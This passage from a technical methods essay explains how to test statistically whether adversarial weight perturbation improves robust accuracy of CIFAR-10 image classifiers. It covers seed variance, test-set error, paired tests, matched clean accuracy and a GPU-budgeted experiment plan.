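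The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated standard deviation of 0.12 points. Five runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.34, and there is reason to suspect it is in the upper part of that range. If two runs disagree on $m$ test images, and each disagreement is equally likely to favor either run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt m$ images. A standard deviation of 0.12 points per run therefore corresponds to about 290 disagreements, or 3% of the test set. But in the CutMix run whose snapshots were compared for weight averaging, any two snapshots disagreed on at least 1,776 images, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.30 points. This is only a rough check, because weight averaging should reduce disagreement and disagreements aren't independent of each other. It still seems prudent to plan for 0.30,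 which makes a half-point gain from one pair of runs 1.2 standard errors.

Reporting only the best run weakens the evidence further. If the team tried four values of gamma, the best run would beat the average of the four by about one standard deviation even if gamma had no effect.

Differences much smaller than half a point can look convincing when they all favor the same setting. Wang and colleagues compared batches with 20% and 30% original images at three training lengths, using 5 million generated images, and called the 20% results consistently better. The 20% batches led by 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points. None of these leads is much more than one standard error, and three differences will all have the same sign a quarter of the time by chance.

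All these calculations assume that AWP leaves the spread between runs unchanged, but none of the repeated runs used AWP. Rebuffi and colleagues found a spread of 0.24 in repeated runs with CutMix, compared with 0.39 without it, although ten runs each are too few to establish that the two spreads differ. AWP and CutMix both prevent robust overfitting, so AWP may also reduce the spread on original data. If AWP did reduce it to 0.24, the standard error of $G_{\text{orig}}$ would fall from 0.32 to 0.26. The only published bound that covers AWP runs is a loose one, that every standard deviation in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* is below 0.40. With 0.40 in all four arms, the standard error would be 0.33 for each gain and 0.46 for $D$. A team can avoid the assumption by calculating the spread of each arm from its own seeds.

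### The test set is also a sample

Repeating a run doesn't address another source of error. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a different 10,000 would give a different score. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that a simple binomial model describes this error well. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is

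$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6335\times0.3665}{10{,}000}}\approx0.48\text{ points}$$

This is four times the measured spread between seeds. Seeds don't reveal it, because every run faces the same test images.

Fortunately, a comparison of two models on the same images is more precise than either score, since images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If $b$ images are correct only with AWP and $c$ only without it, the standard error of the gain, as *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives it, is

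$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

How much this helps depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. Two models at 63.35% with independent errors would disagree in this way on 46% of images, and the standard error of their difference would be 0.68 points. Real classifiers agree much more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. On CIFAR-10, a disagreement rate of 15% would give a standard error of 0.39 points, and a rate of 5% would give 0.22.

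McNemar's test computes a p-value from the same two counts. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates it with two pairs of models. In both pairs, one model is 99.7% accurate and the other 99.6% accurate on 10,000 images. The disagreements split 11 to 1 in the first pair, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, and 25 to 15 in the second, which gives about 0.16. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

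Detecting a small gain requires a large test set. In a worked example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a true gain of 2 points with 10% disagreement between models can't be detected reliably with 500 test images, but can be detected nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. For a gain of 0.5 points and 15% disagreement, reaching the same detection rate requires about 47,000 images. Comparing one pair of models on the CIFAR-10 test set would detect that smaller gain only about a quarter of the time.

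With several seeds, the gain on each test image is the share of AWP runs that classify it correctly minus the share of runs without AWP that do. The mean of these 10,000 differences is the overall gain, and their standard deviation divided by 100 is its test-set standard error. Averaging over seeds reduces random disagreements between runs, so this error shrinks but doesn't fall to zero. It also overlaps with the error from seeds, because an image whose classification changes between runs adds to both. The larger of the two is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty in the overall gain.

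Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test set for so long that overfitting to it is a fair concern, though it affects comparisons between classifiers less than absolute scores. *Cold Case* (2019) gives the example of two classifiers with error rates of 2.0% and 1.7%. After 50 experiments on the same test set, the 95% interval for the first classifier's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, which is too wide to distinguish the two, but a paired comparison can still distinguish them.

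### What to hold equal

The arm without AWP should be as strong as the team can make it, with weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.1. Both arms need the same batch size, because changing it can affect robust accuracy more than AWP does. With 5 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50% by increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048.

Gamma needs a new sweep with the added data, because the published range comes from runs on the original images. Sensible values are 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. The baseline should get the same number of tuning runs, for example on beta. Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing only the hyperparameter search produced, on average, as much variance in results as changing the random initial weights. After the sweep, the team should train the chosen gamma again with new seeds and discard the sweep's scores,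 because selection has inflated them. Bouthillier and colleagues also advise randomizing as many sources of variation as possible. Here that includes the choice of generated images, if the pool is large enough to draw a different subset for each seed.

Computation has to match too, and the fairest baseline uses AWP's extra computation for more epochs. For a 400-epoch run, that means 432 epochs with plain adversarial training (8% more) or 468 with TRADES (17% more). With TRADES, the extra epochs add about 0.4 points. This longer baseline works best as an additional arm, which shows whether AWP is a better use of the computation than longer training. The four original arms keep equal epochs so that $D$ isolates AWP. On the original data, longer training doesn't help, so the additional arm is unnecessary.

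Checkpoints should be selected on held-out training images, never on the test set. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 images, which is enough to avoid a collapsed model but too few to rank two close values of gamma, since half a point is only about five images. Even with 5,000 held-out images, if two models disagree on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference is 0.55 points. It is better to choose gamma from the middle of a range that works than to pick the value with the highest score.

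In runs with 500,000 or more generated images, the last checkpoint is about as good as the best one, and using it avoids the selection problem. But the arms on original data need early stopping. Otherwise $G_{\text{orig}}$ includes the late decline that AWP prevents, and $D$ makes the overlap look far larger than it would to a team that stops early. Picking the better of two runs, as Rebuffi and colleagues do, is acceptable if it is done for every arm. If it is done for only one, luck can add up to 0.2 points to that arm's result on the original data.

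The final scores should come from AutoAttack. PGD is good enough for choosing checkpoints, but it can overestimate robustness by a lot, and by different amounts for different models. In an extreme case from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained with a fast method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The TRADES models of Wang and colleagues score only about 1.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. But the gain from AWP with RST was twice as large under 20-step PGD as under AutoAttack.

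The test should include a small and a large network, because weight perturbation may help one but not the other. With external images, CutMix lowered the score of a WRN-28-10 but raised that of a WRN-70-16. Based on the times Wang and colleagues report, a 400-epoch run takes about 92 A100 GPU-hours for a WRN-28-10 and about 530 for a WRN-70-16.

### Matching clean accuracy

A regularizer can raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Increasing the weight beta in the TRADES loss does the same without extra computation. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 1 million generated images at seven values of beta.

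| Beta | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 7 | 90.39% | 63.29% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Raising beta from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 0.71 points, from 91.83% to 91.12%, and raises robust accuracy by 0.32 points, from 63.03% to 63.35%. If a team kept beta at 3, added AWP, and saw the same changes, it would report a 0.32-point gain in robust accuracy that it could have gotten by setting beta to 5, without any extra computation. AWP would only have moved the model along the existing trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

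Comparing runs at the same beta can also understate the gain from AWP. Above a beta of 5, clean accuracy keeps falling and robust accuracy stays flat. If AWP at a beta of 5 produced 90.39% clean and 63.85% robust accuracy, it would gain 0.50 points of robust accuracy over the run without AWP at that beta, but lose some clean accuracy. The run without AWP at a beta of 7 has the same clean accuracy as the AWP run and only 63.29% robust accuracy, so the gain at equal clean accuracy is 0.56 points. As far as single runs can show, the loss of clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain.

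In general, the fair comparison is

$$G_{\text{matched}}=R_{\text{AWP}}-\hat R_{\text{base}}(C_{\text{AWP}})$$

where $C_{\text{AWP}}$ is the clean accuracy of the AWP model and $\hat R_{\text{base}}$ is the robust accuracy of the baseline at that clean accuracy, read off a beta sweep with straight lines between the measured points. If a team can't afford a sweep, two baseline values of beta on either side of the AWP model's clean accuracy are enough. These baselines need seeds too. Each row of the table is one run, and the 0.32-point difference between betas of 3 and 5 is just under two standard errors even with the optimistic spread.

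In the RST result, AWP gained 0.36 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, slightly less than the 0.45 that Wang's team gained by raising beta from 3 to 5. The two setups use different images and training schedules, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but they give no evidence that AWP beat a retuned baseline.

### What to run on a small budget

A team deciding only whether to use AWP can skip the training runs that use no added data. The plan below is for training a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, using at least 500,000 generated images.

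1. Run the AWP code for a few hundred steps with gamma at zero and check that it reproduces the baseline. This catches most bugs at almost no cost.
2. Train three models with one seed: the baseline, AWP with gamma at 0.0025, and AWP with gamma at 0.005. This takes about 310 GPU-hours. Stop here if neither AWP model beats the baseline.
3. Otherwise take the better gamma and train three AWP models with new seeds, along with three baselines that run for 468 epochs instead of 400. This takes about 650 GPU-hours.
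4. Score all six with AutoAttack, and calculate the gain, its standard error from the six runs, and the change in clean accuracy.
5. If AWP lowered clean accuracy by more than about 0.3 points, train baselines at a higher beta and recalculate the gain at equal clean accuracy.

The stopping rule in the second step is deliberately lenient. If AWP adds 0.7 points at one of the two gammas, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.30 points, that run has only about a one in twenty chance of scoring below the baseline. Robust accuracy on the training images is worth checking before stopping. If AWP lowered it noticeably, the network may be too small or the run too short, and a team that intends to deploy a larger model could reasonably try a single pair of runs on it.

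AWP is worth keeping if, at equal clean accuracy, its gain over the longer baseline is more than 2.8 times the gain's standard error, the usual 5% threshold for three seeds per arm. That requires a gain of about 0.3 points if runs vary by 0.12 points, or about 0.7 if they vary by 0.30. The longer baseline already gains about 0.4 points from its extra epochs, so the required gains over a 400-epoch baseline are about 0.7 and 1.1 points, which a gain like the one with RST wouldn't reach.

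A gain that misses the threshold doesn't prove that AWP has no effect. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* makes this point about comparing classifiers and instead uses an equivalence test, which treats two models as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance. Its margin of 3 points is far too wide here, but 0.4 would be reasonable. Suppose the measured gain over the longer baseline is 0.1 points. With a standard error of 0.10, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and the team can drop AWP with some confidence. With a standard error of 0.25, it runs from −0.4 to 0.6, and the test is inconclusive. The team then has to run more seeds or leave AWP out. Leaving it out is the better default because it saves a hyperparameter and 17% of the computation.

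The six runs on the original data make sense only for a team that wants to publish a claim about overlap. They add about 600 GPU-hours. With three seeds per arm, they can establish a $D$ of one point or more.
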